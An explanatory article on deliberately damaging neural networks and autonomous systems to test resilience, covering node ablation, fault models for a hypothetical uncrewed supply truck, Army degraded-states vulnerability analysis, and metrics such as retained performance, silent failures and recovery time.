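# Testing how neural networks and the systems built on them hold up under damage: node knockout, input fuzzing and module degradation

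## What resilience testing means and where the proposal comes from

Resilience testing of a neural network means deliberately damaging the network, or the system around it, and measuring how this affects its decisions. Testers switch off parts of the network, corrupt the data from its sensors, alter its stored numbers, or remove a whole component such as an object detector. They then compare results on the same tasks before and after the damage. Engineers have long tested ordinary machines in a similar way, for instance by cutting the power to one of two paired computers to see whether the other takes over. Neural networks are harder to test this way because nobody wrote their internal rules line by line, so a tester cannot tell from the code which part does what.

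The proposal to make such damage a regular part of military testing comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that runs three federally funded research centres in the United States. IDA's report *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, May 2020) describes how the Defense Department might gather evidence that systems with artificial intelligence work as intended. One paragraph is about deliberate damage.

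### Nodes, weights and layers

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step is a node. A node takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the node's activation. One common function keeps the sum if it is positive and returns zero otherwise, so that a node with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ has the activation

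a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Most networks also add a constant to the sum, which developers store and adjust like a weight.

Nodes are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. Each layer's activations become the inputs of the next, and the last layer's activations are the network's answer, for example one score for "pedestrian" and another for "vehicle".

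The weights usually start as random numbers. During training, developers run the network on examples with known answers, measure the error, and let an algorithm shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times, and in most products they then freeze the weights. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton point out in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* that such a network stores no copies of the patterns it can produce, only the connection strengths that allow it to re-create them. A tester therefore cannot open the file of weights and find an entry for "pedestrian".

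A module is a larger part of a system, with a defined input and output. It may contain a neural network, an ordinary program, or a sensor with its electronics. The architecture is the arrangement of the modules and the information that passes between them.

### Four places to do damage

A single node can show how the kinds of damage differ. Suppose it has inputs 0.6 and 0.2 with weights 2 and −1. Its activation is then 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0.

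- **Inputs.** Mud on a lens halves the first input to 0.3, and the activation drops to 0.4. The node itself is in perfect order, and the error goes away when somebody wipes the lens.
- **Activations.** The tester forces the activation to zero whatever the inputs are. This is the usual form of node knockout, and it has the same effect on the rest of the network as setting every weight that leads out of the node to zero.
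- **Stored weights.** A corrupted file turns the first weight from 2 into 0.5, and the activation falls to 0.1. The error stays until somebody reloads the file. It can also hide: whenever the first input happens to be zero, the damaged node and the healthy one give the same result.
- **Whole modules.** The tester leaves the arithmetic alone and interferes with what one module hands to another. The detector might send nothing, send its list two seconds late, or send the list from the previous minute.

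Damage at one of these places often spreads to another. A wrong weight produces a wrong activation, which leads to a wrong object list, which the planner receives as bad input. For a tester, the distinction is about where to intervene and how long the fault lasts.

### The argument of 2020

Porter and colleagues approach resilience testing through emergence, their term for effects that arise when parts interact and that no part has on its own. They argue that emergence occurs inside autonomous systems, whose behaviour comes from many interacting subsystems. A new component that touches a single neighbour may still change everything downstream, and feedback loops add further complexity. Some of the behaviour that users want may depend on these interactions, and a small disturbance could remove it. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their view of how many systems will be like this is a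 prediction, and they give no measurement for it.

Their case for deliberate damage then goes as follows:

1. In use, systems will have to work with degraded subsystems. The causes include cyberattack, battle damage, file corruption and ordinary unreliability.
2. The quality of decisions under those conditions matters to the people who rely on the system, so testing should inform them about it.
3. Neural network developers commonly knock out nodes or feed in fuzzed (deliberately corrupted) data and watch how performance falls. The support for this is two works of 2019, by Meyes and colleagues on removing nodes and by Zhou and Sun on testing driverless cars.
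4. Test plans should include both practices and extend them to the entire architecture. Simulations should examine performance when whole modules degrade or disappear.

Subsystems will clearly fail in the field, but extending developers' practice of knocking out nodes to the whole system needs more justification. Developers often knock out nodes to learn what a part contributes or whether they can do without it, and they usually score the result on a fixed set of test data. That score doesn't directly measure the outcome of a mission. A node may also be one of thousands doing related work, whereas a vehicle may carry only one lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

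The request takes up one paragraph of a 119-page report. Porter and colleagues do not say how many nodes to remove, how much noise to add, which modules to start with or how much performance loss is tolerable. They write that their document is "not a how-to guide" and that in places it reduces entire fields to a sentence. Their closing recommendations leave out node knockout and module removal. In the closest recommendation, they ask testers to characterise a system's flexibility, which mostly concerns the cost of retuning the system after an upgrade such as a new sensor. They also want the module tests done in simulation, but they leave the problems of simulating these systems to a planned second part.

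Other parts of the report make the proposal more practical than that paragraph suggests. Porter and colleagues point out that testers can stage realistic exercises with a modular system by changing a label as it passes between modules. For example, the perception module identifies a friendly F-35, but the modules that choose the action receive "J-30", a Chinese fighter. Porter and colleagues consider it "functionally impossible" to make such a change reliably partway through processing in one undivided network. They suggested changing labels only for staging exercises, but testers could also corrupt, delay or delete labels at the same point. The report's call for built-in recording also helps, since a tester who sees only a vehicle's final movement has little chance of tracing which module went wrong.

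The report carries the usual notice that its views are not the Defense Department's official position. Official guidance has since covered related topics. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has separate entries for failure path testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a supervising program steps in when a system leaves safe limits. The department counts black-box components among the field's main difficulties because their performance in untested scenarios remains unknown.

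### Graceful degradation

The expectation that a network can lose nodes and keep working dates at least from the 1980s, when a group of researchers studied parallel distributed processing, in which many simple units send signals to one another at the same time. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted two ways of storing items in such a model. A local scheme gives each item its own unit, so losing a unit loses one item. A distributed scheme stores each item as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many items, so losing a unit should make many items slightly worse. Engineers now use the term graceful degradation for performance that falls gradually as damage grows.

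They also tested this on a network with 30 units for the letters of a word, 20 units in the middle and 30 units for features of meaning. They trained it to link 20 three-letter strings with randomly chosen meanings until it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, but no word was lost entirely. With one unit missing, the network failed 140 of 10,000 tests, or 1.4%. A local scheme with one middle unit per word would have lost one of the 20 words, or 5%.

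In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word. Hinton and colleagues traced this to the units for meaning, which reinforce one another and so pull an imperfect pattern towards the nearest familiar one. They compared it with a reading disorder that follows some brain injuries, in which a patient shown the word "peach" may say "apricot". A tester would call it a silent failure, a wrong output that looks normal and raises no alarm. Testers therefore need to know what kinds of errors damage causes, even when accuracy drops only gently.

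Heavier damage reduced accuracy more. When Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the middle units, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. During retraining, accuracy rose much faster than it had from the same level in the original training, and it improved even on words left out of the retraining.

McClelland and colleagues used the term graceful degradation for a model's response to faulty input rather than to internal damage. Their model stored the names, ages, occupations and other details of the members of two fictional gangs. When a query contained a wrong detail, the intact model still retrieved the right person, unless the mistake made the description fit somebody else better. Tolerance of bad input and tolerance of internal damage are separate properties, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

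Neither result covers the loss of a module. Hinton and colleagues wrote that a system with distributed representations still needs different modules for completely different kinds of thing, and that the representations are distributed within each module. A network may keep working after losing a few nodes because the remaining nodes carry much of the same information, but if the only module that estimates position fails, the rest of the system may have no information about position. IDA proposes extending damage tests from nodes to modules, where redundancy among nodes is no longer a reason to expect the system to hold up.

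### Robustness, fault tolerance and resilience

Porter and colleagues use "robustness" and "resilience" within a few lines of each other without distinguishing them. Much of the literature is just as imprecise, but the distinction is useful to testers.

Robustness is the ability to keep giving right answers when conditions vary but every part still works. A detector that still finds a pedestrian in fog is robust to fog. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering the specified service after a part has failed, generally because the designers provided a spare. Resilience is broader because it allows some loss of service. Decision resilience is how far a system's decisions stay acceptable, or recover, while parts of it are degraded. A vehicle that loses a camera, slows to walking pace and arrives late is not strictly fault-tolerant, because it has missed its specification, but its owners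 may well call it resilient.

*Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) treats recovery as central. It divides the subject into resilience by design, which engineers build in beforehand against disturbances they can quantify, and resilience by reaction, the ability to "bounce back" quickly while the system is running. The disturbances it covers are natural failures of hardware or software, malicious attacks, and unexpected inputs. A disturbance that the system does not handle causes either a hard failure, meaning a crash or a hang, or a soft failure, such as a missed deadline. A silent failure, in which the program keeps running and meets its deadline but gives the wrong answer, does not fit neatly into either category.

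Accuracy on a set of corrupted images is evidence about robustness. Testing resilience also requires agreeing beforehand on which decisions count as acceptable, then recording what the system did when the fault occurred, how long the bad decisions lasted and whether they stopped.

### A supply truck with six modules

As a hypothetical example, an uncrewed truck with six modules carries water and spare parts along a dirt road from a depot to an outpost.

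| Module | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Photographs the road ahead several times a second | Images, to the detector |
| Lidar | Measures distances to surfaces around the truck | A cloud of points in three dimensions, to the localiser, the detector and the safety monitor |
| Localiser | Matches the lidar points to a stored map | The truck's position and heading with an estimate of the error, to the planner |
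| Neural-network detector | Finds people, vehicles and obstacles in the images and uses the lidar points to place them | A list of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score, to the planner |
| Planner | Chooses a path and a speed | Steering and speed commands, to the safety monitor |
| Safety monitor | Compares each command with the lidar distances and a fixed speed limit | The same command or an order to stop, to the steering and brakes |

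Only the detector contains a neural network, so node knockout applies to just one of the six modules. A tester has to degrade the other five with noise, delay, stale data, false data or missing data.

The connections also make some faults worse than others. The camera feeds only the detector, so if it fails, the safety monitor can still use the lidar to stop the truck. The lidar feeds three modules, including the monitor, so a lidar fault can cause driving errors and weaken the check on the truck at the same time. An empty list from the detector can mean either that the road is clear or that the detector has failed in a way that makes it miss everything.

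## Turning cyberattack, battle damage and file corruption into faults to inject

To simulate a cyberattack on a truck, a tester has to inject a specific fault, such as deleting one object from the detector's list or holding back the lidar's points for a second. A fault model links the cause to the injection by describing where an error strikes, what it changes and how long it lasts. Porter and colleagues list four causes, which begin with an intruder in the network, a fragment through the roof, a bad spot on a disk and a worn-out fan. Whatever the cause, the message to the next module ends up missing, late, frozen (the same content again and again), noisy, or complete and plausible but wrong.

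One cause can produce several of these faults. Suppose a shell bursts near the supply truck. If a fragment cuts the camera's cable, the images stop until somebody replaces it. If the blast turns the lidar two degrees on its mount, the lidar keeps sending a full cloud of points, but every surface 50 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres to one side. This error may go unnoticed for days, whereas the cut cable is easy to notice.

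| Cause | What changes, and where | How long it lasts | What the next module receives | Fault to inject | What the injected fault leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | An intruder edits the object list between detector and planner | Until somebody removes the intruder | Plausible but wrong: a real obstacle has vanished | Delete one object from the list as the truck approaches it | An attacker who watches the truck's reaction and then picks another object or moment |
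| Cyberattack | An intruder floods the truck's internal network with messages | As long as the flood goes on | Late messages, then missing ones | Delay every message by one second, then drop half of them | An attacker who uses the flood to cover a different attack |
| Battle damage | A fragment cuts the camera's cable | Until repair | No images | Disconnect the camera | Other parts that the same burst damages |
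| Battle damage | Blast turns the lidar on its mount | Until a mechanic realigns it | Plausible but wrong: everything sits slightly to one side | Rotate every lidar point by two degrees | A loose mount that keeps moving as the truck shakes |
| File corruption | A failing disk scrambles part of the localiser's map | Until somebody loads a clean copy | Noisy or wrong positions on one stretch of road | Scramble the same part of the map | Damage to a backup on the same disk |
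| File corruption | Flipped bits alter the detector's weights | Until somebody reloads the file | Anything from a normal list to a badly wrong one | Alter chosen weights | A file so damaged that the detector never starts |
| Ordinary breakdown | The detector program hangs and its last list stays in memory | Until a restart | A frozen list | Repeat one list for five seconds | The overload behind the hang, which may slow other programs on the same computer |
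| Ordinary breakdown | Dust settles on the lidar's window | Until somebody cleans it | Noisy points, with gaps | Delete 30% of the points at random | Dust that covers one patch and blinds the lidar in one direction |

Besides wear, ordinary breakdown includes software bugs, misconfiguration, programs that compete for the same computer, and downtime for planned upgrades, according to Bagchi and colleagues.

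Testers should inject a sensor fault at the sensor, before its data branch out. When the lidar's mount is bent, all three modules that the lidar feeds receive the same rotated points. The localiser matches them to its map and shifts its estimate of the truck's heading accordingly, so its output and the detector's still agree. A tester who rotates only the points that go to the detector creates a contradiction that real damage would not cause, and a consistency check may then catch the fault only because of that contradiction.

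Porter and colleagues note that the built-in recording they call for could also run in reverse to inject inputs. They acknowledge that this could give an adversary a way in, and they write that developers must decide case by case whether the benefit is worth the risk. For the truck, a sensible precaution is to remove the injection software before delivery and then repeat a few tests on the version without it.

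### Attackers choose the moment

Faults caused by dust or a failing disk occur regardless of what the truck is doing, but an attacker can choose the moment. Suppose that a one-hour drive includes 20 seconds in which failing to detect a pedestrian would lead to a collision. A one-second fault at a random time begins in that window in about one run out of 180, while an intruder who can see the road can start it there every time. Random injection can therefore give a fair estimate of the risk from breakdown but a very poor one of the risk from attack. For attacks, testers need to search for the worst moment and start the fault then.

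Even that search covers only one generation of attacker. Bagchi and colleagues noted that most defences against deliberately altered inputs had been built by simulating a known attack, and offered little or no guarantee if the attacker changed strategy even slightly. Porter and colleagues conclude that testers should estimate how quickly an adversary can develop a new way to exploit the system, and compare that with the time defenders need to counter it. This tests the organisation that supports the truck as much as the truck itself. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, place adversarial testing among the first tasks for 2026 and 2027, because many of the relevant engineering methods were proven in civilian settings without a determined opponent.

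### How armies simulate battle damage

Vulnerability analysts study how weapons damage vehicles and what the damaged vehicles can still do. They can fire at a vehicle, disable its parts by hand, or compute the damage.

Live-fire testing is the most realistic option. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational and live-fire testing, reports that in a programme completed in December 2017, Army and Marine Corps testers exposed complete JLTVs, which are light tactical vehicles, to mines, improvised bombs, overhead artillery, rocket-propelled grenades and homemade explosives. In separate tests they attacked cabs fitted with an armour kit, fired small arms and simulated fragments at the vehicle, and checked the automatic fire extinguishers. Such tests can reveal damage that nobody thought to model, but they destroy expensive equipment, and each shot produces only one of the many outcomes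 a similar shot could have had. The results can also be hard to interpret. According to the National Academies' *Review of the Army's Assessment Methodology for Combat Vehicle Vulnerability*, live firings at the Bradley fighting vehicle in 1986 led to disagreement between the Army's leadership, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and Congress over the role of such tests and what their results meant.

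In a controlled damage test, engineers disable a part of a vehicle by disconnecting a cable, closing a valve or pulling a fuse, then have a crew drive it and measure what it can still do. They know which part is out, and they can undo the damage and repeat the run. But because they chose the damage themselves, they don't learn how likely a hit is to cause it. The crew also faces no smoke, shock or injury. Node knockout and unplugging the truck's camera are both controlled damage tests in this sense.

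### The degraded states method

The third option is to compute which parts a shot would break and which capabilities would be lost as a result. *Degraded States Vulnerability Analysis of a Foreign Armored Fighting Vehicle* (Burdeshaw, Abell and colleagues, 1993) applies the Army's degraded states method to a foreign tank. Nobody fired at a real vehicle for this analysis, although the method can also use lists of broken components from live-fire tests.

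1. The analysts fixed the conditions of the shot: one of four anti-tank munitions, the direction, the range, the spread of the shots, and whether the tank stood in the open or with its hull behind cover.
2. They laid a grid of four-inch squares over the tank as seen from the attacker. For each square, a computer model simulated ten hits with random variation and listed the components that each hit broke. The view from the front had 613 squares, which makes 6,130 simulated hits.
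3. They converted each list into lost capability with fault trees, diagrams of which parts a capability depends on. If parts are in series, losing any one of them removes the capability. If they are in parallel, all of them have to fail.
4. They weighted each result by the chance that a shot would land in that square, and combined the squares into a probability for every state of the tank.

A state has six entries: mobility, firepower, target acquisition, crew, communications and catastrophic kill, meaning the loss of the tank through its ammunition or fuel. Each entry has several levels, such as the four for mobility: no damage, slightly reduced speed, significantly reduced speed and total immobilisation.

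The results for a single square show why analysts simulate the same hit ten times. The tank lost its commander in all ten hits, and in six it lost nothing else. Of the other four hits, two immobilised the tank, one slowed it significantly and three caused a catastrophic fuel kill. These counts overlap because two of the fuel kills also involved damage to mobility. Cutting one component at a time would never produce these combinations.

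The six entries allow 4 × 18 × 3 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 41,472 possible states, but Burdeshaw and colleagues found no more than 250 under any one set of conditions. The 35 most likely states made up 80% of the total probability when the tank stood in the open, and the ten most likely were enough when its hull was behind cover. This is encouraging for anyone with a long list of fault combinations, because the geometry of a hit rules out most of them.

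The Army's older method gave each broken part a fixed score for the resulting loss of function. Losing only the driver counted as a 0.60 loss of mobility. Analysts had often treated the averages of these scores as the probability that a tank could not move at all. For a powerful kinetic penetrator (a solid dart that pierces armour by its speed) fired from the front at one kilometre, the older method gave a mobility loss of 0.55. The degraded states method gave a 5% chance of total immobilisation, 1% of a significant loss of speed, 19% of a slight loss and 75% of no damage to mobility. Burdeshaw and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the older score measures usefulness in combat and includes the crew and radios. Even so, the difference shows how much detail a single average can hide.

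Separate entries can also mislead when read one at a time. In one set of results for the view from the front, the third most likely state was a tank with a catastrophic ammunition kill and the loss of its driver and commander, but its mobility entry showed no damage.

### From the tank to the truck

*The System Capabilities Analytic Process (SCAP)* (Agan, 2010) extended the chain upwards with fault trees that lead from components to sub-systems, functions, capabilities and finally the tasks of a mission. The trees record that a part has failed but not why, so they apply equally to a ballistic hit, bad weather, a worn-out part or chemical contamination. The method was still under trial at the Army Research Laboratory, and one of the two trials was meant to find out whether using it on a complex vehicle would take too much staff time and computing.

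In a small fault tree for the supply truck's ability to stop for an obstacle, the lidar, the safety monitor and the brakes are in series. Losing any one of them removes the capability, unless the brakes engage by themselves when commands stop arriving. Only the camera, the detector and the planner have a substitute. The planner can order a stop when the detector reports an object, and the monitor can order one when the lidar measures a surface too close ahead. Both routes need the lidar, because the detector uses it to place objects, and both need the monitor, because the planner's command passes through it on the way to the brakes.

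A backup can also fail because it is too close to the part it backs up. A National Academies volume on aircraft vulnerability gives the example of putting redundant hydraulic parts for the flight controls on opposite sides of the aircraft, which protects against both gunfire and nearby missile bursts in most situations. A truck with its camera and lidar on the same short mast lacks this protection, and a test that disables them only one at a time will miss the most likely kind of hit, which disables both.

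The tank method transfers less well to the detector. Agan gives a component the value 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and a detector that keeps sending the list from five seconds ago would probably count as working. For functions that depend on conditions, he has the analyst assign a probability of success instead of a fixed 1. For example, an infrared sensor with every part intact may still fail to detect a weak or distant signal. A neural-network detector always needs a probability, because its success depends on the scene even when nothing has broken.

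A tester could instead give each of the six modules six conditions: normal, missing, late, frozen, noisy, and plausible but wrong. That makes 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations, slightly more than for the tank. For battle damage and breakdown, the tester can reduce that number by checking which modules share a mast, a power supply or a computer. This helps much less with cyberattack, because an intruder on the network can disturb two modules at opposite ends of the truck in the same second. The geometry that left Burdeshaw and colleagues with 250 states therefore doesn't rule out combinations here.

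### Measuring the result

Testers have to decide what counts as an acceptable result before they inject any faults. The Army's battle damage manual *TM 9-2350-275-BD* sets this kind of threshold for vehicles. A vehicle with one forward gear and 20% of its armour protection is acceptable if it can do 4 miles per hour on a level unimproved road, its commander can talk to its driver, and it leaks neither fuel nor coolant. It then goes to a workshop for repair after the mission or at the next practicable opportunity. For the truck, an acceptable run might be one that reaches the outpost within two hours without colliding or leaving the road. The criterion has to include the delivery because a truck that never moved would otherwise pass.

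**Retained performance** compares the damaged system with its undamaged self on the same tasks. If P(0) is the share of acceptable runs without a fault and P(s) the share with a fault of severity s, then

R(s) = P(s) / P(0)

A system that succeeds in 90% of runs when intact and 72% when damaged has R = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. Because the ratio removes differences in starting quality, it can make a poor system look good, so testers should also report the intact performance, P(0).

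**The curve of performance against severity** plots R(s) as severity rises. Severity needs a physical unit, such as seconds of delay or the share of lidar points lost. Suppose two trucks receive the detector's list late by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The first retains 1.00, 0.84, 0.68, 0.52 and 0.36 of its performance. The second retains 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.20 and 0.20. Both average 0.68, but the first degrades gracefully and the second collapses between 1 and 1.5 seconds. An operator who can guarantee delays below one second should prefer the second truck, which the average alone would not show.

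**The share of failures that raise an alarm** is the number of unacceptable runs with an alarm divided by all unacceptable runs. Unacceptable runs without an alarm are silent failures. An alarm should count only if it comes early enough for the system or a person to act on it, so the test plan needs a time limit. Testers also have to count alarms in acceptable runs, because a truck that sounds its alarm constantly would score 100% on this measure.

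**Recovery time** runs from the start of the fault until decisions are acceptable again and stay that way. For a fault that ends by itself, testers should also record the time from its end. If the lidar freezes for five seconds and the truck is driving normally again 14 seconds after the freeze began, the recovery time is 14 seconds, nine of them after the lidar came back. Testers should report the share of runs that never recover separately, because leaving those runs out of the average would make the worst systems look quick.

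Several of these quantities appear as requirements in *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a project by the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Its testable requirements include detecting degraded performance, tracing the cause, responding, and retesting. The project also covers whether operators are ready and confident, which a curve of retained performance can't measure. In a simulated minefield, the strategy built on the framework hit fewer mines than the degraded model. SERC's summary gives no counts, so the size of the benefit is unclear, and a simulation is weak evidence about a real minefield.

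### Equal losses, different alarms

Two hypothetical trucks each drive the same 200 routes twice, once without a fault and once with a detector list that freezes for five seconds near an obstacle.

| | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable runs without the fault | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Acceptable runs with the fault | 152 of 200 | 152 of 200 |
| Retained performance | 80% | 80% |
| Failed runs with the fault | 48 | 48 |
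| Failures with an alarm in time | 42 | 12 |
| Silent failures | 6 | 36 |
| Silent share of failures | 12.5% | 75% |
| Alarms during acceptable runs | 30 | 0 |

The two trucks have the same retained performance. If a remote supervisor safely halts the truck whenever an alarm sounds, Truck A has 6 uncaught failures in 200 runs (3%) and Truck B has 36 (18%). The frozen list may not explain all of these failures, since each truck also failed 10 runs with no fault injected. Testers can identify the routes that failed only with the fault, because the runs with and without it use the same routes.

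Truck A's disadvantage is that the supervisor also halts it in 30 of the 152 runs that would have gone well, about one in five. On a quiet supply road this causes some delay, but under artillery fire a needless stop also puts the truck in danger. The better choice may then depend on how quickly the supervisor can check the alarm and let the truck drive on.

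## Removing nodes from a trained network

In the supply truck, node knockout applies only to the detector. Researchers usually call it ablation, but they also use that word for other experiments, such as training a second network without a proposed component to show that the component helps. Those experiments, which developers often run, give evidence about the design, not about damage to a finished network. Pruning does remove parts of a trained network, but the purpose is to make it smaller and faster, so developers look for the parts that matter least. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), a knockout study of object detectors, warns against comparing knockout with pruning because their aims differ so much. A pruning result shows how much a network can lose when somebody chooses the parts carefully, which doesn't happen in real damage.

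### The procedure in order

1. Fix the task and measure the intact network on it. The test examples should be ones that the network never saw in training, and every later run has to use the same examples.
2. Choose what to remove. The smallest choice is a single node. In an image network it is often a channel, a group of nodes that apply the same weights at every position in the picture. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, it can be an attention head, which computes how strongly each word in the input should influence the others. The largest choice is a whole layer.
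3. Choose the value that takes the place of the missing activation.
4. Run the whole test set through the damaged network without retraining it.
5. Score each class separately as well as all classes together.
6. Restore the network and repeat with other parts and with growing fractions, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of a layer. At each fraction, remove several random sets of the same size and report how much the results vary between them.

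Class scores matter because an overall score can hide the complete loss of a class. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 categories with 50 validation images each, so a network that loses one category drops by at most 0.1 percentage points in overall accuracy. If people make up 2% of the objects in the truck's test set, a detector that misses all of them after damage loses at most two points.

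*Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (Pravin, Martino and colleagues, 2023) removes increasing amounts of a network's weights and argues that the performance baseline should change with the amount removed, since a network with every weight at zero cannot match the intact one. It classes weights as fragile, robust or antifragile according to whether performance after their removal falls below the baseline, stays near it or rises above it. This changing baseline is good for comparing parts of a network, but it is the wrong standard for deciding whether a truck that relies on a damaged detector may drive, because people on the road need the same performance however much of the detector is missing.

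For a language model, the usual score is perplexity. The model reads a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability for every possible next token. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities it gave to the T tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and good models score between about 5 and 15 on ordinary English text.

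### What takes the node's place

Suppose a node's activation always lies between 0.7 and 0.9, averages 0.8, and feeds the next node through a weight of 5. In the intact network, the node adds between 3.5 and 4.5 to the next node's sum. A tester can replace its activation in three common ways.

| Replacement | What the next node receives | Change from the intact value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A loss of 3.5 to 4.5 |
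| The node's mean over many inputs | 4.0 | At most 0.5 either way |
| The node's activation on another input | 3.5 to 4.5 | At most 1.0 either way |

The next node might also add a constant of −3.5 and have no other inputs, so that its activation normally runs from 0 to 1.0. Zeroing the first node then keeps the next node inactive on every input, while replacing the first node's activation with its mean holds the next node at 0.5. Using the mean removes only the small variation that carries information about the input. Zeroing also removes the large steady level that the next node's constant was trained to offset.

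The best replacement for a node's activation depends on the question. Zero imitates a dead part that sends nothing. The mean is better for testing whether the network uses the node's information about the input. A value from another input keeps the activation realistic but makes the information wrong. For instance, a tester could run the network on a photograph of a pedestrian while holding the node at the value it had for an empty road. The result depends on which other input the tester picks, so this method needs many pairs of inputs.

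In large language models, setting a few activations to zero can do severe damage, while replacing them with their means has almost no effect. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the numbers that each layer of LLaMA2-7B passes to the next, about 40,000 for one of their short test sentences. Up to four of these were far larger than the rest, and the largest was about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. When they set these four to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting four values of median size to zero did no harm. When they replaced the four huge values with their means from 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

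The explanation is the same as in the small example. Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, so it carried little information about any particular text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses these values as constants.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models and found that zeroing massive activations is not always harmful. Perplexity rose from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Replacing the activations with their mean left perplexity unchanged in all three. They found no clear sign of which models depend on these activations, so each model needs its own test.

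### Meyes and colleagues: digits and photographs

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019), one of the two works that Porter and colleagues cited for the practice, starts with a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by layers of 20 and 10 nodes and then 10 outputs. After training on 60,000 images, it read 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. Meyes and colleagues then removed the 20 nodes in the first layer one at a time by setting each node's incoming weights to zero, which forced its activation to zero because the network had no added constants.

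| Node removed | Fall in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Digit 5 gains 5.7 points although the network as a whole gets worse |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly digits 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Almost only digit 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Four of the 20 nodes behaved like node 6 and contributed almost nothing. Hinton and colleagues got a much more even result in 1986, also with 20 nodes in the middle, where losing any one caused only slight damage. Training can produce either pattern, so a tester cannot assume graceful degradation.

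Overall accuracy is a poor guide to danger. Removing node 19 reduced overall accuracy less than removing node 20 did, but almost all of the loss was on one digit. A vehicle whose detector was damaged in the same way could still detect trucks and trees normally but fail to detect people.

Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of nodes. Some pairs did more damage than the sum of the two separate removals, because each node had compensated for the loss of the other. For one pair, the network still read more than half of the sixes correctly with either node removed, but misread them with both removed. Removing nodes 5 and 10 together improved the reading of fives by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 when they were removed separately. A layer of 20 nodes has only 190 pairs, but a layer of 4,000 has about eight million, so in larger networks testers have to sample pairs or rank the nodes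 first.

The same work also produced a way to rank nodes that takes little computation. The more a node's incoming weights had moved from their random starting values during training, the more its removal usually hurt performance. Meyes and colleagues confirmed this tendency on 20 more networks, 400 nodes in all. The ranking requires a copy of the weights from before training, which the buyer of a finished system seldom has.

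Their second network was VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They removed groups of similar channels, from 1% to 25% of a layer. Larger removals generally did more damage, but the amount varied greatly by layer. Two of the deeper layers were far more sensitive than the others to losing 10% of their channels, while removing 25% from another layer did almost no damage. The network classified some categories better after a removal. Meyes and colleagues had expected the layers nearest the input to matter most, since these pick up simple features that many categories share. They suggest that several parts of the network hold those features, so the remaining parts can compensate when some are removed.

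Retraining the damaged VGG-19 instances with 25% of the channels missing from either of the two sensitive layers brought accuracy back to within one point of the original after one pass through the training images. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. Even after repeated removals that took out about 80% of a layer's channels, retraining recovered accuracy to within four points. A workshop with labelled images and computing power can retrain a damaged network this way. A truck halfway to the outpost has neither, and its weights are frozen, so its performance depends on the accuracy before retraining.

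### Single directions and whole layers

Meyes and colleagues built on knockout work by Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018), who studied "single directions", meaning the activation of one node or of a fixed combination of nodes. Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had memorised their training examples depended more on single directions, and lost accuracy sooner as nodes were removed, than networks that had learned a general rule. A steep knockout curve may therefore indicate that a network has memorised its training data, which would be a reason to test it more thoroughly on new examples.

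Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie (2016) removed entire layers. Their results depended on how the network connects its layers. In a plain network, each layer works only on the output of the one before. If layer 1 computes F₁ and layer 2 computes F₂, the output for an input h is F₂(F₁(h)). Zeroing the output of layer 1 leaves F₂(0), which contains nothing about the input. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to whatever came in:

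output = h + F₁(h) + F₂(h + F₁(h))

Removing layer 1 from a two-layer residual network leaves h + F₂(h), so the input h still reaches the second layer and the end of the network. Veit and colleagues found that removing a single layer from a plain image network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing most single layers from a 110-layer residual network hardly changed its performance. The residual network's error rose gradually as they removed more layers. They explained that the signal can go through each layer or around it, so a network with n such layers contains 2ⁿ routes, and removing one layer leaves half of them.

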